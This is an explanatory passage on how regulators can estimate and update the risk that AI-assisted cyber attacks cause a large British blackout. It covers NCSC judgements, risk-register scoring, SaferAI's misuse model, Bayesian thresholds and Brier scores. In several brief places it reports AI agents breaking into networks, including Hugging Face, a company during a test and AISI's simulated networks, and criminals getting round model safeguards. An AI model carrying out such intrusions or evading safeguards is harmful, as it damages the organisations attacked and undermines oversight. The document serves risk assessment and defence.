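### The NCSC's judgements to 2028

The best-known British judgements on AI and infrastructure come from the NCSC's annual review of November 2026. The wording here follows the NCSC's summary of its chapter on AI and press reports, including *UK cyber agency warns of AI-powered ransomware on infrastructure by 2028* (Constantin, 2026).

| Judgement | Term and range | What a reader would still need to know |
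|---|---|---|
| Attackers will use AI-powered malware in a ransomware attack on critical national infrastructure by 2028 | Highly likely, 80–90% | How much AI makes malware "AI-powered", and whether an attack that locks only office computers counts |
| China, Russia and other states will routinely use AI in cyber operations to achieve their geopolitical goals by 2028 | Highly likely, 80–90% | How often "routinely" is, and how anyone outside an intelligence agency would find out |
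| China intends to use AI against British critical infrastructure | Highly likely, 80–90% | In what circumstances it would do so, and how likely it would be to succeed |
| AI will fundamentally change hostile actors' goals | Unlikely, 25–35% | What would count as a fundamental change |

Taken literally, the last judgement means there is up to about a one-in-three chance that AI will fundamentally change what hostile states and criminals want, which would be surprisingly high. The NCSC may have used "unlikely" in its everyday sense in a summary for general readers. A team that wants to rely on the sentence should ask the NCSC which sense it intended.

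"By 2028" is also ambiguous, because it can mean by the start of the year or by the end. When the review came out, those dates were about 14 and 26 months away. If an attack is equally likely in every month, an 80–90% chance by the end of 2028 means a 58–71% chance by the start, which is "likely" rather than "highly likely". EconoTimes' *UK Cyber Agency Warns AI Malware Could Target Critical Infrastructure* (2026) took the phrase to mean before 2028, while The Straits Times wrote of the next two years.

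The terms can change as people pass them on. The NCSC has also estimated how likely attackers are to use AI to exploit known flaws in old infrastructure technology by 2028. RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure*, an account of a speech by the NCSC's chief executive in June 2026, reports this as "likely". According to EconoTimes, the government told Parliament on 8 July that it was "highly likely". The NCSC may have raised its estimate in those few weeks, or somebody may have changed the word in a summary without realising that this changed the meaning.

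News headlines state likelihood even less carefully. AsiaOne's *UK cyber chief says the UK will face AI cyberattacks* (2026) uses "will face" in the headline but "will likely face" in the first sentence, and both refer to AI cyberattacks in general, not only ransomware. Some of the vagueness comes from officials themselves. In his November speech, Richard Horne, the NCSC's chief executive, spoke of "a real prospect" of an unprecedented rise in incidents in the coming months, a phrase that readers can't translate into a number because it isn't on the yardstick.

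A claim is sometimes highly probable only because it is broad, and a regulator can often learn more from a specific claim with a lower probability. EconoTimes reports that the NCSC handled more than 200 incidents affecting critical infrastructure and the organisations around it in the year to May 2026. With so many incidents, it would be surprising if two years passed without a single ransomware attack using malware that AI had helped to write. Similarly, in May 2025 the NCSC judged that insufficient cyber security would "almost certainly" give capable attackers more opportunity to misuse AI, and it is hard to see how that could be wrong.

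Summaries can easily omit the conditions attached to an estimate, too. The NCSC also saw a "realistic possibility" (40–50%) that critical systems would become more vulnerable to advanced attackers by 2027, but only if defences lagged or stayed the same. It gave no probability for that condition. If the condition had a 60% chance of being met, and systems would become more vulnerable only in that case, the overall probability would be 24–30%, or roughly "unlikely". A summary that left out the condition would overstate the probability by about two-thirds.

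### From a national judgement to one regulator's question

The electricity regulator wants to know the chance that a cyber attack will cut power to at least 50,000 customers for six hours or more. It can't use the NCSC's 80–90% estimate directly, but it can start from it and narrow the claim step by step.

If AI-assisted ransomware attacks on infrastructure happened independently and at a steady rate, an 85% chance of at least one would correspond to an average of about 1.9 attacks over the period, because the chance of none would be e^−1.9, or about 0.15. If 5% of such attacks hit electricity network companies and 2% of those cut the power on the scale in the question (both figures are invented), the expected number of such blackouts would be 1.9 × 0.05 × 0.02, or about 0.002. That is a chance of roughly one in 500.

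The width of the NCSC's range makes very little difference, since the answer would be 0.16% at 80% and 0.23% at 90%. The two invented shares matter far more, because if both were 10%, the answer would be 1.9%. The team should therefore spend its time talking to network companies' engineers and studying the companies' incident records, not working out where in the range the NCSC's true estimate lies.

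This estimate covers only ransomware. About three-quarters of the infrastructure incidents that the NCSC handled in the year to May 2026 were probably linked to states, so the team has to estimate attacks without a ransom demand separately and add them.

### How national risk registers score a threat

Many countries keep a register of the emergencies they should prepare for. Britain has an internal one, the National Security Risk Assessment (NSRA), and a public version, the National Risk Register. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024) published an internal guide that explains which risks the NSRA includes.

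To qualify, an event must have a credible possibility of happening within two years. This generally means evidence of at least a 1-in-100,000 chance in the next year. An attack can also qualify without that estimate if there is credible evidence that somebody has the intent and capability to carry it out and that Britain is vulnerable to it. In one place, the guide wrongly converts 1 in 100,000 to 0.00001% instead of 0.001%, and gives the period as "one to two years" instead of one. A department that used the printed percentage would set the minimum 100 times too low.

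Few AI threats would be excluded as too unlikely, since even the one-in-500 blackout is far above the minimum likelihood, so the other grounds for exclusion matter more. Officials can set a risk aside for later review if they have too little evidence to assess it, which could apply to a serious loss of control. They can also leave out a risk whose consequences resemble those of a more likely one, so a blackout caused by AI agents might be covered only by a general blackout scenario. A general scenario is enough for a hospital buying generators, which it needs whatever the cause, but a regulator that wants to prevent the blackout has to know what would cause it.

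Departments describe each risk as a "reasonable worst case". The Cabinet Office's *Risk assessment methodology*, written for the 2023 public register, defines this as the worst plausible version of an event once officials have discounted highly unlikely variations. Using this standard for every risk stops one department from submitting its best case while another submits its worst. For the electricity regulator, the reasonable worst case might be an attack that leaves a million customers without power for two days in January.

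The likelihood score has to refer to that same scenario. A briefing that put the NCSC's "highly likely" next to a million homes without power would combine the probability of a fairly ordinary ransomware attack with the harm from an exceptional one. This mistake is easy to make when the likelihood and the harm estimate come from different documents.

For attacks, officials estimate likelihood by weighing attackers' intent against their capability and the target's vulnerability, then convert the percentage to a score from one to five. On the 2023 scale, anything above 25% scores five. Each score covers probabilities about five times as high as the one below it, so the other boundaries are roughly 5%, 1% and 0.2%. Three of the five scores therefore fall within the yardstick's "remote chance", which means the register can separate rare events from very rare ones and the yardstick can't. But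 everything from "unlikely" upwards scores five, so the register would show no difference between the NCSC's "unlikely" and its "almost certain".

The 2023 register also used different periods to assess likelihood, two years for attacks and five for accidents. Suppose an AI system that controls part of the grid has a 2% chance each year of causing a blackout through its own error, and the same chance of causing one because an attacker has taken it over. The error would score four, with a 9.6% chance over five years, while the attack would score three, with a 4% chance over two. The accident looks more likely only because it is assessed over a longer period. It is also unclear which period would apply to an AI agent that breaks into a company during a test, since no person intended the attack.

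Impact covers seven kinds of harm, including deaths, disruption to essential services, economic damage and public outrage. Officials score each from zero to five and combine the scores. Both the impact and likelihood scales are logarithmic, so multiplying the two scores is not a sound way to rank risks. For example, a risk that scores five for likelihood and two for impact has the same product as one that scores two for likelihood and five for impact. If each step in impact meant ten times as much harm, the rarer, more severe risk would do about eight times as much harm on average.

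The internal assessment scores only single events. It records linked risks, which share a cause or cause each other, and compound risks, where one event makes another worse, but it does not score the combinations. The worst AI scenarios for a power network may well be combinations, such as an attack on several companies during a cold spell. In the 2023 edition of the public register, the Cabinet Office discussed AI itself among chronic risks, which are slow and continuous and which the underlying assessment had stopped scoring. The register's chart did not plot AI as a separate risk.

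### SaferAI's model of cyber attacks

Neither the yardstick nor the register shows how an estimate would change if AI improved. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) tried to show this for nine kinds of attack in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*. Most of the lead researchers work at SaferAI, a nonprofit also helping to build the EU's model of CBRN risk. The researchers argue that developers usually measure a model's capabilities and add safeguards once these pass a threshold, so nobody knows how much risk the model posed or how much the safeguards reduced it.

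Their method has six steps:

| Step | What the researchers did |
|---|---|
| Select scenarios | Worked with four security experts to choose nine that represent the main kinds of attack, including ransomware and disruption of infrastructure |
| Build a model of each | Combined the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance of success and the damage per success. They split the attack into steps using MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods |
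| Estimate the baseline | Used threat intelligence and past cases to estimate the harm with little or no AI. One expert checked each baseline |
| Choose indicators | Took AI models' scores on Cybench, a set of hacking-competition problems, and BountyBench, which uses flaws in real software |
| Estimate uplift | Asked experts what each number would become if attackers had an AI with a given score |
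| Combine the estimates | Ran a Monte Carlo simulation to get a range for the total yearly damage |

In the fifth step, nine experts took part in a Delphi study of only one of the nine scenarios, giving two rounds of estimates with a discussion in between. To get estimates for many scenarios with fewer resources, the researchers also had language models simulate experts with different backgrounds, and one human expert checked the results for implausible values.

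A Monte Carlo simulation estimates a range for the total damage when the inputs are uncertain. The computer picks a random value for each input from the range an expert gave, calculates the damage, and repeats this thousands of times. If 90% of the results lie between $10 million and $300 million, that is the range for the total. The researchers did this for each expert and pooled the results.

In seven of the nine scenarios, the AI systems available at the time raised the estimated harm above the baseline. The estimates were considerably higher still for a future AI that could do every task in the two benchmarks. Neither skilled nor unskilled attackers consistently benefited more from AI. All four factors contributed, so AI seemed to increase both the number of attacks and their quality. It helped most with breaking in, running malicious code and doing the final damage.

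The simulated experts gave lower totals than the human experts, and the difference grew as the AI became able to do harder tasks. They mostly agreed with the humans on the chance that an attack would succeed, but often expected much smaller increases in the number of attackers and attempts. The study relies on simulated experts for most of its scenarios, so if they were too cautious, the totals for those scenarios are too low. But nobody knows the true values, and the human experts may instead have been too pessimistic. The simulated experts also gave narrower ranges, especially for the most capable AI, where there is the least evidence to justify certainty.

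Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions at this stage. "Seven out of nine" counts the outputs of models that rest on human or simulated judgement, so it is not a measured frequency. The study is more useful for showing where experts disagree. Their estimates varied much more for quantities, such as the number of attempts, than for probabilities of success. Network companies' records of attempted intrusions could replace some of this guesswork with counts.

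A team that copies the method has to decide how to combine its experts' estimates. Suppose five experts put the chance of a blackout at 0.5%, 1%, 2%, 4% and 20%. The median is 2% but the average is 5.5%, almost entirely because of the 20% estimate. The person who gave it may have misread the question or may be the only one who knows about a certain piece of equipment. The team should find out which before it chooses a figure, and publish the spread as well.

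### How small changes multiply

The four factors make it possible to see why modest help from AI could matter a great deal. In this invented example, every input rises by between 20% and 60%:

| | Without AI | With AI | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attackers | 100 | 120 | 20% |
| Attempts per attacker each year | 10 | 15 | 50% |
| Chance of success | 5% | 8% | 60% |
| Damage per success | $1 million | $1.2 million | 20% |
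| Expected damage per year | $50 million | About $173 million | 246% |

Without AI, 100 attackers make 1,000 attempts, and 50 succeed, causing $1 million of damage each. With AI, 120 attackers make 1,800 attempts, and 144 succeed, causing $1.2 million each. The number of attackers rises by 20%, attempts per attacker by 50%, the success rate by 60% and damage per success by 20%. Because these increases multiply (1.2 × 1.5 × 1.6 × 1.2 ≈ 3.46), expected damage rises about 3.5 times, from $50 million to about $173 million. Adding the four percentages would give a rise of only 150%, to $125 million, and counting only the higher success rate would give $80 million.

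Errors multiply in the same way. If each of the four AI figures could be wrong by a factor of two in either direction, and the errors were independent, the total could be wrong by a factor of about four, giving a range of about $43 million to $690 million. That range includes the estimate without AI. If all four errors went in the same direction, the total could be wrong by a factor of 16. The ratio between the two columns may be more reliable than either total, since some errors, such as a wrong count of criminal groups, would affect both columns equally.

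The total also doesn't show how the damage is distributed. An average of $173 million a year could come from 144 ordinary attacks every year or one $1.73 billion disaster every ten years. An insurer might treat the two alike, but an electricity regulator shouldn't, because customers can cope with many small failures more easily than with one long national blackout.

### Thresholds from Bayesian networks

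A regulator or developer might want to decide in advance what level of risk is unacceptable. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) examined the cyber thresholds that AI companies had published by 2025 and found most of them poorly connected to evidence or to specific threat models. Microsoft's threshold depended on "meaningful uplift" to attackers of low or medium skill. Magic, a smaller developer, was unusually specific about the attacker, a talented computer science student with three months and $1 million of computing. But its threshold was that this student would have a "substantial chance" of breaking critical infrastructure, and it did not put a number on that chance. Several companies that acknowledged cyber risk, including Nvidia, had no threshold for it.

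Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, propose probability-based thresholds, calculated with Bayesian networks. A Bayesian network is a diagram of uncertain facts, with links showing which facts affect which others and by how much. New evidence about one fact changes the probabilities of the others too. The network can combine different kinds of evidence, such as test results, incident reports and expert opinion. Their example is phishing.

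A very small invented network for the electricity regulator has three facts. One is whether an AI agent can cross from a real office network to the control machines, which the team believes has a 30% chance of being true. The others depend on it:

| | If the agent can cross a real network | If it can't |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of passing a simulated test | 90% | 40%, because the simulation is easier |
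| Chance that a serious attack causes a blackout | 10% | 1% |

Before testing a new model, a regulator might estimate a 30% chance that it can cross a real network. If a serious attack has a 10% chance of causing a blackout when the model can do this and a 1% chance when it can't, the overall chance of a blackout is 0.3 × 10% + 0.7 × 1%, or 3.7%. The model then passes a simulation that it would have a 90% chance of passing if it could cross a real network and a 40% chance if it couldn't. The chance that it can cross a real network rises to (0.3 × 0.9) ÷ (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.4), or about 49%, and the chance that a serious attack causes a blackout rises to 5.4%. That would exceed the regulator's threshold if it had been set at 5%.

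This threshold takes account of how well the test predicts a real attack, which a threshold based on the test alone does not. It would also take account of better defences. If companies halved the chance of a blackout in both columns, the chance given the same test result would be 2.7%.

The weakness is that the result depends heavily on numbers nobody has measured. If agents that can't cross a real network passed the simulation 80% of the time instead of 40%, the chance of a blackout after the test would be only 3.9%. If they passed 10% of the time, it would be 8.1%. A company could argue for a number that kept it below the threshold. A regulator should therefore publish these numbers for criticism, or test how the result changes when they vary, before attaching any legal consequence to the threshold.

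### Forecasts by people and machines

Some inputs depend on how fast AI will progress, and the team may turn to forecasters for those. In late 2026, forecasters disagreed widely about when AI would match the best human researchers. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, expected in its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026) that AI able to replace the best AI researchers would arrive in 2027, unless people deliberately slowed its development. Before that update, the author with the earliest forecast had put the chance of its arrival before 2029 at only 50%. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expected AI to match the best AI researchers within a couple of years. The researcher Ege Erdil, in a debate that Patel published the same month, gave about a 20% chance that rapid self-improvement would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. Erdil's median date for full automation was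 2040.

These forecasts are not all about the same event, since an AI could replace AI researchers years before it could automate all work. The forecasters also read one another's work, and many of them changed their minds in the same few months for similar reasons, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks.

The team can leave the dispute unsettled and ask how much the answer would change its own estimate. Suppose the chance of the blackout in the regulator's question is 2% if AI progresses steadily and 4% if it speeds up sharply before 2029. Someone who thinks a speed-up has a 20% chance should put the chance of the blackout at 2.4%, and someone who thinks it has a 65% chance should put it at 3.3%. That difference is too small to affect most decisions. If a speed-up raised the chance of the blackout to 20% instead of 4%, the two estimates would be 5.6% and 13.7%, and the disagreement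 about dates would matter a great deal. It may be easier to find out how well network companies could withstand much better attackers than to predict when such attackers will arrive.

AI bots now forecast almost as well as professionals in contests. Ben Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (December 2026) compared ten professional forecasters with ten of the best bots on questions set by Metaculus, a forecasting platform, between May and August. The professionals led by 0.26 points per question, a statistical tie, down from about 20 points in spring 2025.

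Bots make it affordable to ask hundreds of small questions and repeat them every week, which no regulator could pay professionals to do. However, contest questions resolve within months, and few concern events as rare as an attack that cuts the power. Bots with similar training may also make the same mistakes. SaferAI's simulated experts gave narrow ranges, which is another reason for caution. A team could use bots for first estimates and for questions that resolve quickly, and have people who know the network estimate the rare and severe events.

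### Whether these probabilities mean anything

Some people think that trying to estimate the likelihood and severity of these threats is a mistake. The economist John Maynard Keynes wrote in 1937 that there was no scientific basis for calculating the probability of a European war or of a new invention becoming obsolete. The same could apply to an attack by AI agents on a power network, because there is no long record of such attacks from which to calculate a frequency. Experts disagree about which factors belong in the model and what their values are, which planners call deep uncertainty. Attackers can also change their plans after reading the assessment. A number such as 2.4% may then make a guess look like a measurement, and officials may stop looking for attacks that nobody thought to include.

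The usual reply is that anyone who sets priorities already relies on probabilities, whether or not they write them down. Suppose the regulator rejects the £40 million measure that would prevent £400 million of damage if criminals used open-weight models as they do in Open Frontier. If it cares only about average cost, it is acting as though the chance of criminals doing so is below 10%. Nobody can criticise that estimate if the regulator doesn't state it.

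The reply is strong but slightly overstated. In 1961 Daniel Ellsberg described a choice between two urns. One holds 50 red balls and 50 black ones, and the other holds 100 red and black balls in an unknown mixture. Many people would rather bet on the known urn whichever colour wins. No single probability explains this, because anyone who thinks red is less likely than 50% in the unknown urn should think black is more likely. Their choices make more sense if they have a range in mind, perhaps 40–60%, and prefer to be careful. A regulator may likewise reasonably spend more to guard against a threat because its probability is so uncertain.

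There is also some evidence that probabilities for one-off events are informative, since good forecasters keep beating poor ones in contests. This evidence is much stronger for forecasts over months than for forecasts over many years. For a two-year assessment, it is sensible to give a range of probabilities, state the assumptions behind it and check whether the decision would change at either end. Planners can also compare measures without estimating likelihoods, which is more useful for later years.

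The electricity regulator's team might finally write something like this, with invented figures:

| Part | Wording |
|---|---|
| Likelihood | There is a remote chance (about 1–4%) that between 1 January 2027 and 31 December 2028 a cyber attack will cut power to at least 50,000 customers of a British network company for six hours or more, if companies add no defences beyond those they have promised |
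| Effect of the new measures | They would reduce this to about 0.5–2% |
| Severity | In the reasonable worst case, a million customers would lose power for two days in winter. The chance of this is about a tenth as high |
| Confidence | Low. The estimate assumes that AI agents can't reliably get from office networks to control machines, and only one company has tested this |
| How to raise confidence | Run the same test at three more companies, at least one of which has older equipment |

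## Keeping the assessment current and scoring old judgements

The electricity regulator's team now estimates a 1–4% chance of a large blackout by the end of 2028. The estimate assumes that AI agents can't reliably get from office networks into control machines, but a model released next spring could prove that wrong with most of the period still ahead. The team needs a way to notice such a change, revise the estimate and tell everyone who relies on it. It should also check its old judgements, because the regulator can't know how far to trust the team's "remote chance" without knowing how often the team has been right.

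### Six ways to keep up

| Method | What the team does | Main cost | When it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed editions | Rewrites the whole assessment on a set date, such as every November | Months of work, including consultation and approval | Something important happens just after publication |
| Interim updates | Publishes a page or two on one development | A few days' work each time | Updates pile up and nobody corrects the main text |
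| Continuous indicators | Measures the same things every week or month | Getting the data, and building new tests when models master the old ones | The measure stops following the danger |
| Signposts | Agrees in advance on a value or event that forces a review | Reviews after false alarms | The danger comes by a route that nobody listed |
| Expiry dates | Gives each judgement a date after which nobody may rely on it without a fresh check | Regular rechecking | Busy staff renew judgements without reading them |
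| Change log | Records the old wording, the new wording and the reason | A few minutes per change | People write "updated for clarity" |

Only a full edition makes analysts recheck all their judgements together. For example, faster patching might lower the chance that an attacker gets in, while a shortage of engineers makes any blackout longer. A team could publish a good short update on each change without ever recalculating the overall risk.

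Indicators can take months to develop. AISI spent five months building Zero Energy, its hardest simulated company network, and AI models solved it the first time AISI used it, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change*.

Expiry dates work better on single assumptions than on whole documents. The assumption about AI agents might expire after six months, because developers release new models at least that often. An estimate of how long engineers take to restart a substation by hand could last until the companies change their staff or equipment. If a judgement expires before anyone has time to recheck it, the team can keep it in the assessment and mark it as expired, so the regulator still knows what the team used to think.

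A change log takes the least effort of these methods, and it is probably the one that teams neglect most. It records why an estimate changed, which readers can't tell from the new figure alone. If the estimate rises from 2% to 4% because attackers have improved, the regulator may need new measures. If it rises because the team found a mistake in its arithmetic, the danger was always that high, and the regulator should look again at decisions it has already made. If the team has only changed its definition of a blackout, the danger hasn't changed.

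### Signposts for the electricity regulator

With invented values, the team's signposts might look like this:

| Indicator | Signpost | Response |
|---|---|---|
| How far intruders get into network companies' systems, measured every quarter | An intruder reaches a control machine | Review the blackout estimate within two weeks |
| AI results on simulated control equipment, checked whenever AISI publishes | An open-weight model completes the simulation | Repeat the test at a real company within three months |
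| Time from the publication of a flaw to the first attack, compared with the time companies take to patch | Attackers are faster for two serious flaws in a row | Ask the regulator to consider a temporary order |
| Staff who have rerouted power by hand in the past year | A company has too few to cover a night shift | Review the estimate of severity |

The team should set these values before it sees the results. An official who has just told network companies that their defences are adequate has a reason to explain away bad news, and can do so more easily if nobody has agreed on what would count as bad news.

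Signposts also produce false alarms. If the team had ten signposts, each with a 5% chance of tripping falsely in a given quarter, at least one would do so in about 40% of quarters. The team could spend much of its time on reviews that change nothing. It can avoid some of these reviews by requiring a phone call to check the data before a full review, or by using fewer signposts.

None of the four signposts would have warned the team about drone attacks on substations, which GAO's investigators planned with a chatbot's help. So any analyst should be able to call for a review without waiting for a signpost.

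### Public editions and private briefings

The International AI Safety Report, the scientific synthesis by Bengio and colleagues, began with fixed editions. An interim report came out in May 2024 and the first full report in January 2025. Two short "key updates" followed before the second full edition in February 2026. The October 2025 update covered new capabilities and what they meant for risk, and the November 2025 update covered safeguards and risk management.

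The updates helped between editions, but by December 2026 the latest full edition was out of date on cyber attacks. Bengio and colleagues had finished gathering its evidence before agents broke into Hugging Face and before any model completed even AISI's easier simulation of a company network.

The EU AI Office buys regular private briefings instead, where it can ask questions. The contractors who give the briefings also build its risk models, so they can explain which step of an attack a new result affects. But outsiders can't see the briefings, so they can't correct them. A contractor may also be slow to report evidence against its own risk model.

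By contrast, scientists anywhere can criticise the synthesis, and a regulator that cites it in court can show the judge the text, but it was not written with a particular order to network companies in mind. A small regulator that can't afford contractors could take the settled science from the public editions and write its own one-page notes on whatever has changed since.

### What real-time monitoring lacks

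In April 2026 the research organisation RAND published a review of how people forecast artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defined mainly as AI that can do most economically valuable work at least as well as people. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, found that the field lacked:

- forecasts whose outcomes are already known, which would show whose forecasts to trust
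- tests that models don't quickly master and developers can't easily game
- continuous, real-time insight into what models can do
- independent checks on the most influential forecasting models

The lack of real-time insight comes partly from secrecy. The most useful evidence on whether AI is speeding up AI research, such as what developers' systems contribute to the code, is in internal records that outsiders don't have. Sarma and colleagues suggest that a trusted consortium could pass such data to regulators or independent evaluators. They think annual assessments will be too slow if AI with transformative capabilities arrives in the late 2020s. They would then want monitoring more like that in quantitative finance, where analysts follow many imperfect measures at once and watch for sudden breaks as well as trends.

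Sarma and colleagues propose, among other measures, asking AI researchers how much AI helps them. But their review also cites a METR trial in which experienced programmers worked 19% more slowly with AI tools, even though they believed the tools had made them 20% faster. This is a good reason to combine measures, as Sarma and colleagues recommend, and not to let any signpost depend on impressions alone.

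They also give examples of triggers for reassessment, including AI that can complete software projects of several weeks without help and the automation of more than half of AI research. A regulator would have to rewrite both before using them. METR could test something close to the software trigger if somebody specified the projects and the success rate. But nobody has agreed on how to measure the share of AI research that is automated, and a developer might pass 50% without anyone outside knowing.

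Language models did most of the drafting of RAND's review, while people directed the work, checked the facts and revised the text. If others can do this reliably, full editions will become cheaper and assessors can publish them more often. But a team that drafts an edition in a day may still need weeks to check it.

### The NCSC's assessments since January 2024

The NCSC has used almost every kind of update. Its publications on AI and cyber attacks show how the pace has changed:

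| Date | Publication | Apparent prompt | View of the pace of change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 January 2024 | Assessment of the next two years | The AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park | Assumed no major breakthrough |
| 7 May 2025 | Assessment to 2027 | The NCSC's annual conference | Expected "technical surprise" |
| 22 June 2026 | Joint statement with allies | New frontier models, which it did not name | "Not years, it is months" |
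| November 2026 | Annual review, and an assessment to 2028 | The calendar | Change under way, but attacks not yet rising to match |
| 24 November 2026 | Blog post | Reports from organisations under attack | A "marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September |
| 1 December 2026 | Blog post | A test result from AISI | A "major step change" |

The gaps between full assessments were about 15 and 18 months. But in late 2026, the NCSC issued three important statements within a month, two of them in response to events.

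In *The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat*, published in January 2024, NCSC analysts expected AI to help attackers mainly with social engineering, meaning tricking people into giving away access. They thought attackers would still depend on human expertise to find flaws and move through a network. They assumed that no significant breakthrough in transformative AI would occur within the two years the assessment covered, and told readers to keep that assumption under review.

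They also said that more numerous, complex and damaging cyber operations would show that attackers had learned to use AI effectively. But this indicator rises only after people have been harmed, and it can rise for reasons unrelated to AI.

A government minister, Pat McFadden, presented the May 2025 assessment at the NCSC's conference as a declassified intelligence assessment, according to Tech Monitor. The conference explains when the assessment was published better than why, and the most important change from 2024 was in the content. The NCSC now expected the most significant development to come from AI that helps attackers find and exploit software flaws. The assessment also covered attacks on AI systems themselves, which the 2024 one had left out. It no longer assumed that there would be no breakthrough, and warned that surprise was likely. This was more honest, but it gave readers less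 to check, because a breakthrough is easier to recognise than a surprise.

In June 2026, six heads of cyber security agencies issued a joint statement, *The AI shift in cyber risk*, on behalf of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of Australia, Britain, Canada, New Zealand and the United States. It warned company leaders that frontier AI would fundamentally transform both attack and defence, and that assumptions about cyber risk could go out of date within months. It used no terms from the probability yardstick. Mishcon de Reya's *Five Eyes on AIs* (2026) noted that ten days before the statement, the US government had placed export controls on Anthropic's models Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which it lifted on 30 June. The timing suggests, but doesn't prove, that the controls and the statement were connected.

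Three months after the warning, software makers were issuing patches at record rates, but nobody had seen a comparable rise in attacks, according to Martin (2026) in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*. This was still the case on 3 November, when the NCSC launched its annual review, Martin (2026) reported in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*.

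Three weeks after that, the NCSC announced a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks that had begun in September. Attackers were taking software that security professionals had built to test clients' defences and running it with cheap open-weight models or illegally resold access to closed ones. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, reported that one such tool, Artex, was said to be behind a break-in at the European Commission in October. The NCSC stressed that the attackers were exploiting old weaknesses and that their tools were noisy and so easy to detect.

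The two November statements may be compatible. Officials had looked for a rise in attacks exploiting the many flaws that AI was helping to uncover, while the later post described attacks through forgotten keys and other familiar mistakes. Reports for September may also have arrived late. But as often happens with interim updates, a network company that read only the annual review would have missed the change.

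The December post responded to the Zero Energy result. According to KBY Technologies, the NCSC told organisations that a cyber risk analysis from 2025 or earlier was now likely out of date. This should worry anyone whose own analysis relies on the NCSC's May 2025 assessment, even though that assessment nominally runs to 2027. The NCSC also advised organisations to patch internet-facing systems within hours instead of days.

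Publishing quickly made the NCSC's judgement less precise. It called it "possible – perhaps likely" that the latest models could compromise a proportion of British company networks. Only "likely" is on the yardstick, so the phrase could mean almost anything up to 75%, and the size of the "proportion" is unknown. There may not be time for the usual checks when a blog post has to appear on the same day as a test result. The electricity regulator could treat the post as a reason to review its estimate, but not as a new estimate.

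### A scenario setting that events overtook

GO-Science wrote its first AI scenarios in 2023, but the edition on the government's website is dated April 2025. By then, developers had released models that reason step by step, and a Chinese company had published the weights of one. A reader who thought the scenarios were written in spring 2025 might have concluded that GO-Science had considered these developments and thought them unimportant. To prevent this, an assessment should give the date its evidence ends next to its publication date.

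Part of the June 2026 edition went out of date much faster. At the lowest capability setting that GO-Science thought plausible for 2030, AI can't drive breakthroughs by itself. In September 2026, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. Live Science reported in *Why would you ruin your career?* (September 2026) that about 10,000 AI agents had found it in 88 hours. In October, OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central open question in theoretical computer science, which Scott Aaronson described in *The Mathocalypse* (October 2026). A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, also found with AI, followed in November.

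These proofs show that the setting is too low to be a lower limit for 2030, at least in mathematics, because AI will almost certainly still be able to do whatever it can do in 2026, even if governments or companies restrict who may use it. People still chose the problems and started the agents, but if the setting still fits only because a person has to name the problem, it no longer describes weak AI.

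The proofs don't show that AI can make breakthroughs in fields that depend on slow experiments, such as medicine, and they don't turn Take-Off, the scenario with the most capable AI, into a forecast. They are poor evidence about attacks on a power network, since proving a theorem and breaking into a company take different skills. The Zero Energy test is more useful for assessing such attacks. In that test, the models formed hypotheses, designed experiments and built their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its earlier simulations.

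Two of the five scenarios use the overtaken setting, and the electricity regulator can repair both. The danger in Open Frontier comes mostly from who has the models and how weak the defences are, so the team can raise the capability score and keep the rest of the story, although the outcome becomes worse for network companies. Slow Burn needs more work because the team would have to explain why so few people use AI that can do so much. The revised Slow Burn would give the published set the scenario it lacks, in which AI is highly capable but adoption is low.

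### The Brier score

GO-Science gave its scenarios no probabilities, so nobody can score them. For judgements that do have probabilities, the usual measure is the Brier score, named after the meteorologist Glenn Brier, who proposed it in 1950 for weather forecasts:

Brier score = (p − o)²

Here p is the probability the forecaster gave, and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A 30% judgement scores (0.3 − 1)² = 0.49 if the event happens and (0.3 − 0)² = 0.09 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. Answering 50% always scores 0.25, so a team whose average is above 0.25 would have scored better by answering 50% every time.

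Forecasters get their best expected score by giving their honest opinion. Suppose an analyst believes the chance of an event is 30%. Reporting 30% gives an expected score of 0.3 × 0.49 + 0.7 × 0.09 = 0.21, where lower is better. Pretending to be surer by reporting 10% gives 0.3 × 0.81 + 0.7 × 0.01 = 0.25, and reporting 50% to avoid committing also gives 0.25.

A single score means little, because an event with a 30% chance should happen three times in ten. Even 20 such judgements are a small sample, because a perfectly calibrated team would expect about six of the events to happen but could easily see anything from two to ten.

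The Brier score also barely separates different estimates of a rare event. If there is no blackout by the end of 2028, an estimate of 2% will score 0.0004 and one of 0.01% will score almost zero. If there is a blackout, they will score 0.96 and nearly 1.00, although the first estimate was 200 times higher. A logarithmic score, which is the negative logarithm of the probability given to what happened, separates them better (3.9 and 9.2 if there is a blackout). But the team would still need a blackout to learn much. It can learn sooner by forecasting smaller, more frequent events, such as how many network companies will find an intruder next quarter or how many will patch a serious flaw within a week.

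### Scoring British judgements from 2023 to 2025

Some British judgements about AI are now old enough to score. In this table, each probability term counts as the midpoint of its range on the yardstick. The scores are provisional because "to 2027" could mean the start or the end of that year.

| Judgement | Probability of the event | Events up to December 2026 | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK government, 2023: AI is unlikely to fully automate hacking by 2025 | 30% | No known case by then | 0.09 |
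| NCSC, 2024: more advanced uses of AI in cyber operations are unlikely before 2025 | 30% | No public evidence of any | 0.09 |
| NCSC, 2025: skilled criminals will highly likely get round safeguards on AI models and security-testing tools, and sell the results | 85% | Attackers widely use testing tools with open-weight models or resold access | 0.02 |
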